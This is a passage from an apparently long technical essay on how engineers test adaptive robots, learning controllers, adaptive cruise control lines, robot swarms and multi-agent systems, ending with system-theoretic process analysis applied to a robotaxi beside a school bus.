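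The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the disturbance. If one disturbance destabilises the system in nine minutes, one a tenth as large will take fifteen hours. A tester who watched only the output for an hour would then pass the controller, even though a recording of the parameter would show it moving within minutes. Here again, access to the machine's internals matters more than the number of runs.

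In the 1983 report version, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that such algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. They were milder in the published paper, accepting the algorithms where a backup known to be stable can take over. This arrangement is similar to the runtime assurance in the Pentagon's later guidance. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Åström suggested monitoring whether the incoming signals contain enough information to learn from, and switching off the adaptation when they don't.

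Later researchers restored some of the guarantees with a method called projection, which stops each parameter at a preset limit. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that with suitable limits the whole system stays bounded for a specified class of omitted dynamics, and demonstrates this on the example that Rohrs and colleagues used. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove a related result in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear systems in which the controller can measure every state.

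These proofs matter to the claim because they cover later behaviour without predicting what the machine will encounter. If the system is stable for every value the parameter can reach, an engineer need not know which value it will have later. The guarantee holds only if the real machine belongs to the specified class. Engineers can check that by shaking the machine at one frequency after another and measuring its response, which is a typical reductionist test.

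### A robot that finds a new gait

Adjusting a few gains is enough when the same basic behaviour still works, but a walking robot that has lost a leg needs a different gait. Cully, Clune and colleagues (*Robots that can adapt like animals*, 2014) built a six-legged robot that finds a new gait by trial and error.

Most of the work happens before the robot enters service. A gait has 36 parameters, too many to search quickly, so the researchers classified gaits by the fraction of time each of the six legs touches the ground. Each fraction could be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, which gives $5^6$, or 15,625, types of gait. A computer simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and kept the fastest it found of each type. The resulting map contained about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

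When the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed with a camera. It then revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If it tries a gait with a predicted speed of 0.30 metres per second and reaches only 0.05, the predictions for all gaits that use the legs in a similar way fall, so the next attempt is usually quite different. The search ends when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the highest remaining prediction. For example, if the robot reaches 0.22 and the highest remaining prediction is 0.24, it stops, because 90 per cent of 0.24 is 0.216.

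Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed after the search with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait, metres per second | Gait after the search, metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
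| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight attempts. The slowest 5% of searches took more than 134 seconds, so the claim in the paper's summary of recovery in less than two minutes is slightly too strong. A robotic arm, tested with 14 different combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

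A tester can therefore study the adaptation in a controlled experiment by removing one leg at a time, repeating the search and recording the range of results. The tester can learn that the robot usually finds a usable gait within two minutes without having to predict which one.

But the tests also depend on the contents of the map, which the computer built for an intact robot. If no gait in the map works after some unusual damage, each failure lowers the predictions and the speed that the robot accepts as good enough, so it may settle on a very poor gait. The results also provide little evidence about safety during the search. A small robot can make eight clumsy attempts on a laboratory floor without serious harm, but a heavy robot on a staircase may be wrecked on its first attempt.

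### Adaptation with frozen weights

A neural network can adapt without changing its weights if its inputs include a record of recent events. In the notation $y = f(x, z)$, only the stored state $z$ changes. Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu, Deepak Pathak and Jitendra Malik demonstrated this on a four-legged robot in 2021 with Rapid Motor Adaptation. They trained the robot's networks in simulation while varying friction, load, motor strength and terrain. One network learned to make the robot walk using a summary of these conditions. Another learned to estimate the summary from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands.

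The real robot has to estimate the friction and the load from its recent movements, because nobody supplies those values. If a foot slips, the movements differ from those on firm ground, the estimate changes, and the robot walks differently a fraction of a second later. The robot managed the steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, although its training had included no stairs.

This kind of adaptation is the easiest to test, because a reset clears it completely. Its memory also lasts only about half a second, so once the robot has been off a patch of ice for that long, the ice can affect its next step only through the robot's current posture and movement. Tests of a few seconds can therefore exercise the whole memory.

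Newer robots use much longer records. In 2025 Min Liu, Pathak and Ananye Agarwal presented LocoFormer, a single network that controls many different legged and wheeled robots, including some not included in its training. It can adjust to added weight and failed motors. Its record covers several attempts at walking, so a robot that falls in early attempts can do better in later ones, still with frozen weights. The reset works as before, but a test must now last long enough to include several falls because, as with finite-state machines, its length is determined by how much history can affect a response. The order of events may also matter.

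### Learning in service, and forgetting

Some robots change their neural-network weights during use. In 2022 Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela, Danijar Hafner and colleagues published DayDreamer, in which a four-legged robot learned without any simulation to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers then began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly. The results of a test run just before the first push would have been out of date ten minutes later.

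Testers can start several copies from the same weights, give them different experiences and compare the results. Developers can also limit learning to the time between periods of use. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model called π*0.6 partly on its own robots' attempts at tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots' output more than doubled and their failure rate roughly halved. Each round of this kind of training produces a new frozen version, which testers can examine before anyone uses it.

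When a network learns something new, it may lose an ability it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose the delivery robot calculates how many metres to leave in front of a person as

$$d = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if there is a person ahead, and $x_2$ is 1 if the ground is wet. The right distance is 1 metre on dry ground and 3 metres on wet ground. The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$ give both answers.

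Both weights start at 0, and the robot first works only on wet ground. Both inputs are 1, so the usual learning method changes the weights equally until they reach 1.5 and the distance is 3 metres. During the dry month that follows, $x_2$ is 0, so only $w_1$ changes, and it falls to 1. The next time it rains, the robot leaves 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres, which is half a metre too little, although it has had no new data from wet ground. Some weights would suit both conditions, but learning only from recent dry-ground data did not keep the wet-ground distance correct.

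If the dry month comes first, the weights end at 2 and 1. The distance on wet ground is correct, but on dry ground the robot leaves 2 metres instead of 1. Two robots that have the same experiences in different orders therefore behave differently. Ten kinds of experience can come in 3,628,800 orders, so a tester can try only a sample. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing stored examples of old conditions into the new training. A tester can check whether this works for the orders in the sample.

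### Alternating learning and evaluation

Researchers developed a standard way of measuring these effects for Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. *L2Explorer* (2022), which describes a simulated environment for such tests, divides an agent's experience into learning blocks and evaluation blocks. The agent practises one task in a learning block, and evaluators then measure its performance on all the tasks of interest before the next learning block. Repeating this gives a record of how each ability changes over time instead of a single score.

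Suppose the delivery robot learns to cross kerbs, then to pass through crowds, then to use lifts. The table gives its success rate on each task in the evaluation after each learning block.

| Evaluated after learning about | Kerbs | Crowds | Lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerbs | 0.95 | not yet learned | not yet learned |
| Crowds | 0.88 | 0.90 | not yet learned |
| Lifts | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Backward transfer measures how later learning has affected earlier tasks. In its common form, it is the average change on each earlier task between the evaluation just after the robot learned it and the final one. If $R_{j,i}$ is the success rate on task $i$ after learning task $j$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

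$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Here that is

$$\frac{(0.70 - 0.95) + (0.85 - 0.90)}{2} = -0.15$$

The negative sign means that the robot has forgotten part of what it could do. Researchers define backward transfer in different ways. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) reports it as a ratio, where a value above 1 means improvement. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) calculates it from errors instead of successes, so forgetting gives a positive number. A reader who compares results from different papers without checking the definitions may rank the worst system first.

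An average can also hide a dangerous loss. A robot whose performance fell by 0.40 on kerbs and rose by 0.10 in crowds would have the same score of −0.15. For a robot that works beside a road, a tester should set a separate minimum for each ability that affects safety.

Other measures in the programme compare the agent with a specialist trained on one task and assess how much practice the agent needs to match it. Forward transfer measures whether experience of one task gives the agent a better start on another. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) calculates it only for the first two tasks in a sequence, to keep the result easy to interpret. A good score therefore does not show that earlier experience would help the agent on its tenth task.

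The evaluation blocks are controlled tests of the kind that is inadequate according to the claim. Repeating them between periods of learning reveals a trend, and repeating them on many copies with different sequences shows how much the trend depends on experience. But the evaluators choose the tasks, so losses in an ability they don't measure, such as stopping for a wheelchair, will not appear in any of the scores.

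### Changes that nobody announces

In the lifelong-learning tests, the evaluators decide when the agent moves to a new task. Another DARPA programme, SAIL-ON, which began in 2019, tested agents on unannounced changes that independent teams designed and kept secret from the developers. The test domains included a pole balanced on a moving cart, the board game Monopoly and a version of the video game Angry Birds. An evaluator might alter gravity, introduce an unfamiliar object or change a rule, and leave the change in place for the rest of the trial.

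The evaluators scored detection and recovery separately. Suppose a trial has 100 episodes and the change comes at the start of the 41st. An agent that reports a change at the start of the 46th has a detection delay of five episodes. If it reports one in the 30th, that is a false alarm, and the trial doesn't count as a correct detection even if the agent later notices the real change. Without this rule, an agent that reported a change in every episode would have a perfect detection score.

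To measure recovery, the evaluators compare the agent's performance after the change with a baseline from before it. If an ordinary agent kept the pole up for an average of 190 time steps before the change, and the adaptive agent averages 152 afterwards, the score is 152/190, or 0.8. That agent could be permanently a fifth worse, or it could drop the pole immediately in 12 episodes and then balance it as well as before in the other 48. The difference is important for a robot near people, so testers need the whole curve as well as the average.

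An agent can score high without adapting if the change hardly affected it. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calls a system robust if noise in its surroundings has less effect on it, and resilient if it adapts to avoid failure. Testers can distinguish robustness from resilience by running a second copy of the agent with adaptation turned off. If both copies score 0.8, adaptation contributed nothing to the score.

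In 2023, Wiktor Piotrowski, Roni Stern and colleagues published results for the pole and cart, using an agent that planned its moves with an explicit model of the physics. When the cart and pole did not move as predicted, the agent searched for a revision to the model that would explain the difference. It adapted quickly to a class of changes, and people could read the revised model to see what the agent had inferred. But the search covers only the kinds of revision that the designers built in, which sets a definite limit on the changes the agent can adapt to.

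In the same year, Chathura Gamage, Vimukthini Pinto and colleagues tested people and several software agents on physical puzzles based on Angry Birds. They combined eight kinds of change with five kinds of physical situation, such as rolling and falling objects. Some agents that played the normal game well did much worse after a change, so skill before a change was a poor guide to performance after it. The agents that could adapt usually did so more slowly than people.

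### Whether the scores carry over to other kinds of change

As with the school buses, a run of successes supports a claim only about cases like those in the test. If a walking robot recovers from many randomly chosen leg injuries, that isn't evidence that it can handle a software fault or an icy floor. Testers can't draw a fair sample of all possible changes because nobody has a list of them.

Testers can get some evidence by withholding whole families of changes from developers. For example, developers might tune an agent on unfamiliar objects and altered gravity, while evaluators test it on altered rules. If results on the known families repeatedly predict results on the withheld ones, testers have some reason to expect them to predict results on the next family too. This evidence is weaker than the guarantee for a controller with limited parameters, because the next family may differ more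 than any previous one.

Testers can better judge where adaptation will stop working if they know how it works. The MH-96 could change the gains, so it could compensate for anything that made the controls more or less effective, but not for a misleading display. The six-legged robot can change which legs it uses, but only within its map. Nobody can identify such limits in advance for a network that changes all its weights, so testers have to rely much more on trials.

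Adaptive software can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to adapt. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes Remote Agent, a program that controlled a NASA space probe 60 million miles from Earth and could make new plans when hardware failed. Despite a year of extensive testing, it froze soon after taking control because two processes were each waiting for the other. The timing that caused this had never occurred in the tests. The fault was in the component that requested new plans, so the program could not recover by making a new plan. Engineers restarted it two days later, and it completed its objectives.

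The failures of the adaptive controllers suggest a test that doesn't require guessing the next kind of damage. On the X-15, saturated signals hid the tremble that the gain rule depended on. In the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, a small oscillation in the measured output made the parameters drift. The six-legged robot would have a similar weakness if damage affected the camera that measures its speed, because it would choose gaits based on false results. In each case the adaptation depends on a few measurements, which a tester can list without knowing everything that might corrupt them.

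To test a delivery robot that adjusts its braking point after each delivery, the tester would falsify the wheel speeds and recorded stopping distances one at a time, varying the size and duration of the error. The tester would then measure how far the braking point moves, whether it stays within a safe limit, and how long it takes to return once the readings are correct again.

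## Behaviour that arises between vehicles, robots and people

The tests in the previous sections assess one machine at a time, even when other traffic surrounds it. But a group can behave badly even when every member meets its specification, because each member's response becomes the next one's input. Testers can sometimes predict this behaviour from measurements on a single machine. Prediction is much harder when the members learn from each other, or when nobody has measured how they respond.

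### How a dip in speed grows along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the one in front, usually by measuring the gap with radar. To test whether a single car is locally stable, an engineer can have a leader drive at constant speed, disturb the follower slightly and check that it returns to the right gap.

String stability is a stricter requirement that applies to a whole line of cars. When any car's speed oscillates, the speed of the car behind it must not oscillate by a larger amount, at any frequency.

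Suppose each car amplifies a dip by 10 per cent. The leader slows by 5 km/h, the first follower by 5.5 and the second by 6.05. After ten cars the dip is

$$5 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 13 \text{ km/h}$$

and after thirty it would be 87 km/h, enough to stop traffic that was moving at 80. An engineer who tested one car would see it slow by half a kilometre per hour more than its leader, which breaks no rule about gaps or collisions.

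Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review the research and give the mathematical conditions. For small disturbances, a car's acceleration is approximately

$$\dot v = a\,g + b\,v + c\,u$$

where $g$ is the amount by which the gap exceeds its proper value, $v$ is the change in the car's own speed and $u$ is the change in the speed of the car in front. If the car in front oscillates at frequency $\omega$, the amplification $A$ follows from

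$$A^2 = \frac{a^2 + c^2\omega^2}{(a-\omega^2)^2 + b^2\omega^2}$$

The car is locally stable if $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative. To keep $A$ at or below 1 for every frequency, the controller must also satisfy $b^2 - c^2 \ge 2a$.

The simplest controller in the review adjusts the car's speed according to the gap alone. If its intended time gap is $T$ seconds and it takes roughly $\tau$ seconds to adjust, the condition for string stability is $T \ge 2\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, a car that follows 1.5 seconds behind its leader is locally stable but not string stable. Each car amplifies oscillations that repeat every 15 seconds the most, by about 3 per cent, and over fifty cars these grow fivefold.

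The tester also has to choose the right period of oscillation. *NOVA* (2026) uses a computer search to find formulas for how drivers follow one another. One of these formulas amplifies only oscillations with periods longer than about 39 seconds. At 90 seconds, a typical period for a jam, each vehicle makes the oscillation 0.65 per cent larger, and twenty vehicles together make it about 14 per cent larger. A two-car test with a few sharp stops would probably miss this growth.

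### Jams on a circular track

Human drivers amplify disturbances too. In 2008 a Japanese team published an experiment in which 22 cars, spaced evenly on a circular track 230 metres round, formed a jam with no obstacle or junction to cause it.

The same team then tested how many cars it takes to form a jam (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013, *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*). College students drove between 10 and 40 identical cars round a 314-metre circle in an indoor baseball stadium, with a target speed of 30 km/h, while a laser scanner recorded every car's position. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams appeared with 28 or more. In one session, the cars in the jam were nearly stationary, while the jam itself moved backwards round the circle at about 20 km/h.

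A tester who stopped at 25 cars would have had little warning that adding three more could cause a jam. Repeating a test could also give a different result, because with 28 to 30 cars, traffic sometimes flowed freely and sometimes jammed at the same density.

These results come mostly from the second day. On the first day, speeds did not fluctuate more as the number of cars rose, even with 40 on the track. Tadaki and colleagues thought the drivers had been extremely cautious, and left out all the first-day sessions except the warm-ups. That is reasonable for a study of how jams form, but the first-day results also show that a tester could not predict a jam from the number of cars without knowing how people would drive that day.

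### Testing the cruise control in ordinary cars

Adaptive cruise control doesn't vary from day to day as a human driver does, so its response is easier to measure. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. In each test, one car followed another whose driver changed speed on a fixed schedule. Some changes lasted at least 30 seconds, and others were five-second dips of 6 to 20 mph. The team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving.

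The manufacturers do not publish their control software, so the team fitted a formula with five adjustable numbers to each car's behaviour. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance. A hand check using the published values for one large saloon at its shortest distance, ignoring the sensor delay, gives $a = 0.052$, $b = -0.381$ and $c = 0.338$. This makes $b^2 - c^2$ about 0.031, well below the 0.104 required for string stability.

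The team then tested the prediction on a line of eight cars. A computer-controlled leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven of these saloons followed with cruise control on. Each braked harder than the one ahead. When the last car fell below 25 mph, its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car.

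A simulation based on the two-car tests had predicted that the dip would grow, but by less than it did. The paper's figures for the simulated dip are inconsistent, ranging from about 16 to 21 mph. The team had fitted the simulation's formula to gentle oscillations, and it generally matched the cars least well in sudden dips, which may explain part of the difference.

A traffic wave is a clear case of emergent behaviour, since a car driving alone cannot produce one. Controlled tests of one follower at a time still revealed this property and its approximate size, although Luther argues that taking a complex system apart hides such properties. This result counts against rejecting reductionist testing for every system with emergent behaviour. But the method worked because the engineers knew which effect to look for, and because each car responds mainly to the one directly ahead. This let them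 combine the responses of single cars into a prediction for the line.

An unstable system does not necessarily amplify every disturbance. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 luxury electric car was also string unstable, but that simulated lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances. The team that tested the seven models notes that commercial systems might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, but it left that comparison for later work.

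In most other tests, cruise control on sale at the time was also unstable. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, a Dutch team drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable and risked collision. Researchers disagree about whether a longer gap solves the problem. Longer gap settings promoted stability in an analysis of several other experiments, but all seven of the American models were unstable at their longest setting.

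Earlier simulations had been much more optimistic. In one, giving cruise control to a fifth of vehicles almost eliminated congestion. The real controllers reacted more slowly than the simulated ones because manufacturers gave priority to a smooth, comfortable ride. In tests in Sweden, their response times ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. The simulations covered the whole road, as complex-systems testing should, but they were misleading about these cars because they modelled the controllers incorrectly, an error that measurements on individual cars corrected.

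Radio links between cars can shorten the delay. The review describes a trial in which four cars were unstable under ordinary cruise control but stable when they exchanged data. Stability still depends on the gap between cars. In simulations for *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), a line of linked cars was not reliably stable with gaps of 0.2 seconds but was stable with gaps above 0.4 seconds.

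### One car that smooths the traffic

A car can make a traffic wave grow or shrink, depending on how it responds to the car ahead. Suppose twenty drivers on a circular track each amplify a wave by 10 per cent. The wave grows 6.7-fold as it passes through all of them, so one more car can cancel the growth by passing on only 15 per cent of the speed change. It can do this by driving steadily at the average speed and leaving a gap that absorbs the stopping and starting ahead.

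In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. In each, they let a stop-and-go wave form before changing how one car drove. They told the other drivers to follow as if in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. A trained human controlled the one car's speed in the second experiment, and software controlled it in the other two.

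The table compares traffic during a wave with traffic in the best period after the change. The spread is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars.

| Who or what controlled the car | Spread of speeds, metres per second | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a target speed set by observers | 3.31 to 0.64 | down 42.5% | up 14.1% |
| Trained driver with a target speed set by observers | 2.36 to 1.19 | down 22.1% | up 9.8% |
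| Software that estimated the average speed itself | 3.85 to 1.74 | down 28.1% | down 2.5% |

These figures are favourable because each experiment ran once, for less than ten minutes, and the team chose the best period. In the first experiment, the best result came at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second. At 8.0, the car was faster than the traffic around it and the wave returned. When the team went back to 7.5, the traffic was in a different state, and the spread was 1.14 instead of 0.64.

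Drivers on a multi-lane motorway can move into any gap. In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into the traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), 276 cameras on 40 poles cover all lanes along 4.2 miles of this road, so researchers can follow the surrounding vehicles as well as the automated ones.

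*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of the 100 cars, which drove in the morning rush hour. The car's software repeatedly calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One left room to stop safely, one brought the car towards a target speed and one anticipated the braking of the car ahead.

The variance of speed was 50 per cent lower in the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared at about 600 metres. This is a 29 per cent reduction in standard deviation, compared with 50 to 81 per cent on the circular track, so the effect was smaller on the open road. The result comes from one car on one morning, but it shows that an effect found in a simplified experiment can persist, in weaker form, among drivers who are free to change lanes.

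### Cyclists who get used to careful cars

Ten minutes on a test track gives drivers little time to change their habits, but over months people may learn how automated cars behave and act differently around all cars. Thompson, Read and colleagues (2020) explored this in *The perils of perfect performance* with an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who each follow their own rules and respond to those they meet. The model contains cyclists, human drivers, and automated cars that never hit anyone. It has no pedestrians, although the paper mentions them.

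Each simulated cyclist has an expectation $V$ that cars are automated and will give way. After an encounter with an automated car, it changes by

$$\Delta V = r(\lambda - V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the highest value the expectation can reach and $r$ is the learning rate. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe how animals and people learn that one event goes with another. With $r = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 1$, for example, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78. If the cyclist meets no automated cars for longer than a set memory span, $\lambda$ becomes 0 and the expectation fades.

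The cyclist is less likely to give way at a junction when the expectation is higher. Drivers learn to watch for cyclists by the same kind of rule, and become more careful as they meet more of them. A conflict (a potential crash) becomes more likely when a cyclist who has stopped giving way meets a driver who has not learned to look out for bicycles.

In the first experiment, 2,000 human-driven cars and 500 bicycles moved around a grid of streets, and the researchers added 500 automated cars halfway through. Conflicts between cyclists and human drivers rose 2.6 per cent, from 54.7 to 56.1 per time step, although the automated cars caused none. When the researchers added 500 human-driven cars instead, conflicts rose 15 per cent.

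In the second experiment, automated cars gradually replaced all the human-driven ones. Conflicts fell, but at first more slowly than the number of human drivers. The decline sped up once about half the cars were automated. By then cyclists were stopping less and travelling faster, so the remaining drivers met them more often and became more careful. The researchers say it is unclear whether this would happen on real roads.

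A maker of automated cars could not discover the extra conflicts by testing its own cars, because those cars perform perfectly. The conflicts would not appear in the fleet's crash statistics either, because the crashes would involve other people's cars.

The evidence for the model is indirect. The learning rule is well established in psychology, and an earlier road study found that experience influences what drivers and cyclists expect of each other. But Thompson and colleagues describe the model as a way of exploring possibilities and did not try to represent travel times, speeds or traffic volumes accurately, so the 2.6 per cent figure is not a forecast.

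Some details also fit poorly with the paper's interpretation. The learning rate is a product of several factors, including how easily cyclists can recognise an automated car and how strongly they intend to ride safely. Under this formula, careful cyclists learn faster than careless ones and so stop giving way sooner, which seems the wrong way round. The paper also recommends making automated cars easy to distinguish from others, but raising the recognition factor from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 1.0 hardly changed the number of conflicts, which went from 55.9 to 56.2 and then 56.1.

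Engineers studying cruise control measured how single cars responded and then calculated how a line of them would behave. Thompson and colleagues had no comparable measurements of cyclists, so they ran the model with 81 combinations of values in each of its three set-ups. Controlled experiments could narrow down those values. Volunteers on a cycling simulator could ride for some hours among cars that always give way, and experimenters could then measure how often the volunteers pull out in front of a car that doesn't. A city could check the prediction by filming junctions before and after robotaxis arrive and counting how often cyclists give way to human drivers, with similar junctions elsewhere for comparison.

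### When one robot holds back a swarm

A robot swarm consists of many simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, without a central controller. Designers often expect swarms to tolerate faults because any robot can take another's place. In work published in 2013, Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield tested this expectation by causing failures in a swarm of small robots that travel together towards a beacon. The movement towards the beacon arises from the way the robots keep their distance from one another.

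A robot that failed completely did little harm, because the others could treat it as an obstacle and leave it behind. A robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked was a greater problem. Its neighbours still reacted to it as a member of the group and stayed close, which held the swarm back. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that, with such partial failures, a swarm becomes less reliable as it grows.

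Extra robots can add risk as well as spare capacity. Suppose each robot has a 1 per cent chance of losing only its motors during a mission, and one such robot is enough to stop the swarm. Ten robots then have a 90 per cent chance of arriving, but a hundred have only a 37 per cent chance. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because a swarm can sometimes pull free of the failed robot.

Testers can look for such effects by disabling one function in one robot and measuring how far the whole swarm gets. They vary one factor at a time, as in reductionist testing, but judge the result by how the group performs. If they only switched robots off entirely, the swarm would look safer than it is.

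### Testing self-organisation in isolation

When a group can work around faults, those faults are also harder to find. Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues (2016) call this error masking in *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms*. A self-organisation algorithm rearranges the members of a group as conditions change. If it produces a poor arrangement, the members may compensate by working harder, so a tester who watches only the whole system sees nothing wrong.

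One example is a simulated electricity grid in which up to 1,000 wind, solar, water and biogas plants form groups, and each group has to supply a share of the demand. When changing weather makes some groups' output much harder to forecast than others', an algorithm regroups the plants. A fleet of robots that divides itself into teams would raise the same testing problem.

The team isolated the algorithm by simulating everything around it. Random sequences of weather and other conditions, with realistic probabilities for each change, triggered the regrouping. Nobody can write down the best grouping for every situation, so the oracle checked only whether the result obeyed fixed rules, above all that every plant belonged to exactly one group. It checked once after the algorithm had calculated the new grouping and again after the plants had adopted it.

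The second check alone was not enough. If the algorithm leaves two plants out of its new plan, they receive no instruction and stay in their old group, and the final arrangement still obeys the rules. A tester can see the mistake only by looking at the plan itself.

The team inserted four faults in one algorithm and five in another, and ran about 3.7 million test cases. The check on the plan found every type of fault. The check on the final arrangement found none of the four in the first algorithm, because the procedure that carried out its plans always left each plant in exactly one group. Passing a test of the whole system may therefore be weak evidence that its parts work correctly, and a fault the test misses could show up later if an update removes whatever was hiding it.

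Random testing was inefficient even with access to the plan. One fault affected a rarely used step in which groups exchange plants, and about 2 per cent of test sequences revealed it. When the team fixed the number of groups, the algorithm could no longer split or merge them and had to use exchanges, which raised the share to about 30 per cent. As with finite-state machines, knowing how the program worked greatly reduced the testing needed.

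The tests reached more than 99 per cent of the simulated environmental conditions on average, but only about half of the possible changes from one condition to another. They could therefore have missed a fault that appears only after a particular change in the weather.

Because the team isolated the algorithm by replacing the others with a simulation, it could not see two real algorithms disturb each other. All the simulated plants also moved in step, so the tests left out situations in which some have already received new instructions and others haven't. In a group of robots, delayed messages could easily cause such a situation. Testers therefore need to test the group as well as the isolated algorithm, since each test can find faults that the other misses.

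### Test plans for groups that learn

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to combine such tests. Its hypothetical example is a network of satellites that monitors shipping, follows suspicious vessels and keeps learning in orbit. The V-model usually starts by testing small parts and works up to the complete system. The framework adds testing throughout the satellites' service and feeds the results into later updates and designs.

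The plan uses many cheap tests on the parts and a few expensive ones on the whole. Testers would first test the software that assigns tasks to satellites in many simulations, using combinatorial designs to cover the types, sizes and locations of ships, and add tests where the results were most uncertain. They would then feed simulated sensor readings to real satellite hardware, using a smaller set of scenarios chosen from the first results. Once the network was in orbit, a few qualified ground teams would each work through several scenarios, so that testers could separate differences between teams from differences between scenarios.

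Learning increases the number of arrangements that may need testing. Six identical satellites can occupy six positions in 720 ways, but when the satellites are new, these arrangements are all equivalent, so testing one is enough. After a year in orbit, each satellite may have learned different things or suffered different damage, so swapping two of them could change the result. The same applies to a fleet of delivery robots that learn separately.

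Lanus and colleagues describe a plan they have not tried out, and they leave open how far tests of single tasks can predict the success of the whole mission. For cruise control, engineers had a formula that turned one car's response into a prediction for a line of cars, and even then the real dip was larger than predicted. No such formula exists for satellites that divide up work and learn from the outcome. Their operators could start by recording what the tests of the parts predict for each mission and comparing it with what the network does. If the predictions became less accurate as the satellites learned, the operators would know that the old test results were becoming out of date.

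## Finding failures that nobody listed in advance

The test plan for the satellites begins with a list of ships, places and missions. Most test plans begin with a similar list, which can leave out the situation that later causes an accident. Engineers have three main ways to find situations missing from the list.

| Method | What the tester starts with | What the tester does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
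| System-theoretic process analysis | A diagram of who or what controls what | Considers how each command could be dangerous | Accident scenarios and safety requirements |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and the probabilities of disturbances | Trains a program to cause a failure with likely disturbances | A likely path to failure |
| Designed experiments | A set of conditions and their ranges | Runs a balanced sample of combinations, then looks more closely near the failures | A map of where the system works |

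### Examining who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding hazards by analyzing a system rather than running it. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it to cover accidents in which no part has failed. Such accidents can happen when working components interact unsafely, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the handbook's four steps. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws the control loops, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out what might cause them.

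Suppose a robotaxi company wants to prevent its cars from hitting a child beside a school bus. In the innermost loop, the car's software steers and brakes, and the sensors measure the result. In the next loop, a remote assistant watches the car's video and responds to its requests for help. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) distinguishes this assistance from teleoperation, in which a remote person is more directly involved in driving. In the outer loops, the company trains the assistants and updates the software, and regulators set rules for the company.

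According to the handbook, a command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the assistant's message that the car may continue driving.

| How the message could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It does not arrive | The car stays put and blocks an ambulance | Too many cars are asking for help at once |
| It arrives when the car should wait | The car passes a bus that is loading children | A parked lorry hides the stop sign on the video |
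| It comes too early or too late | The bus turns on its red lights after the assistant looks but before the car moves | Delay in the video or the answer |
| It applies for too long | The car meets a second bus and still acts on the first answer | The software sets no time limit on advice |

Each cause leads to a requirement and a test. To guard against delay, engineers could require the car to check the bus's lights again just before moving. A tester on a closed road could then switch on the lights at that moment. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes how Khastgir and colleagues generate test scenarios for automated driving from unsafe commands. The result is still a list of tests, but the list comes from the system's structure, so it can include situations that have never caused an accident.

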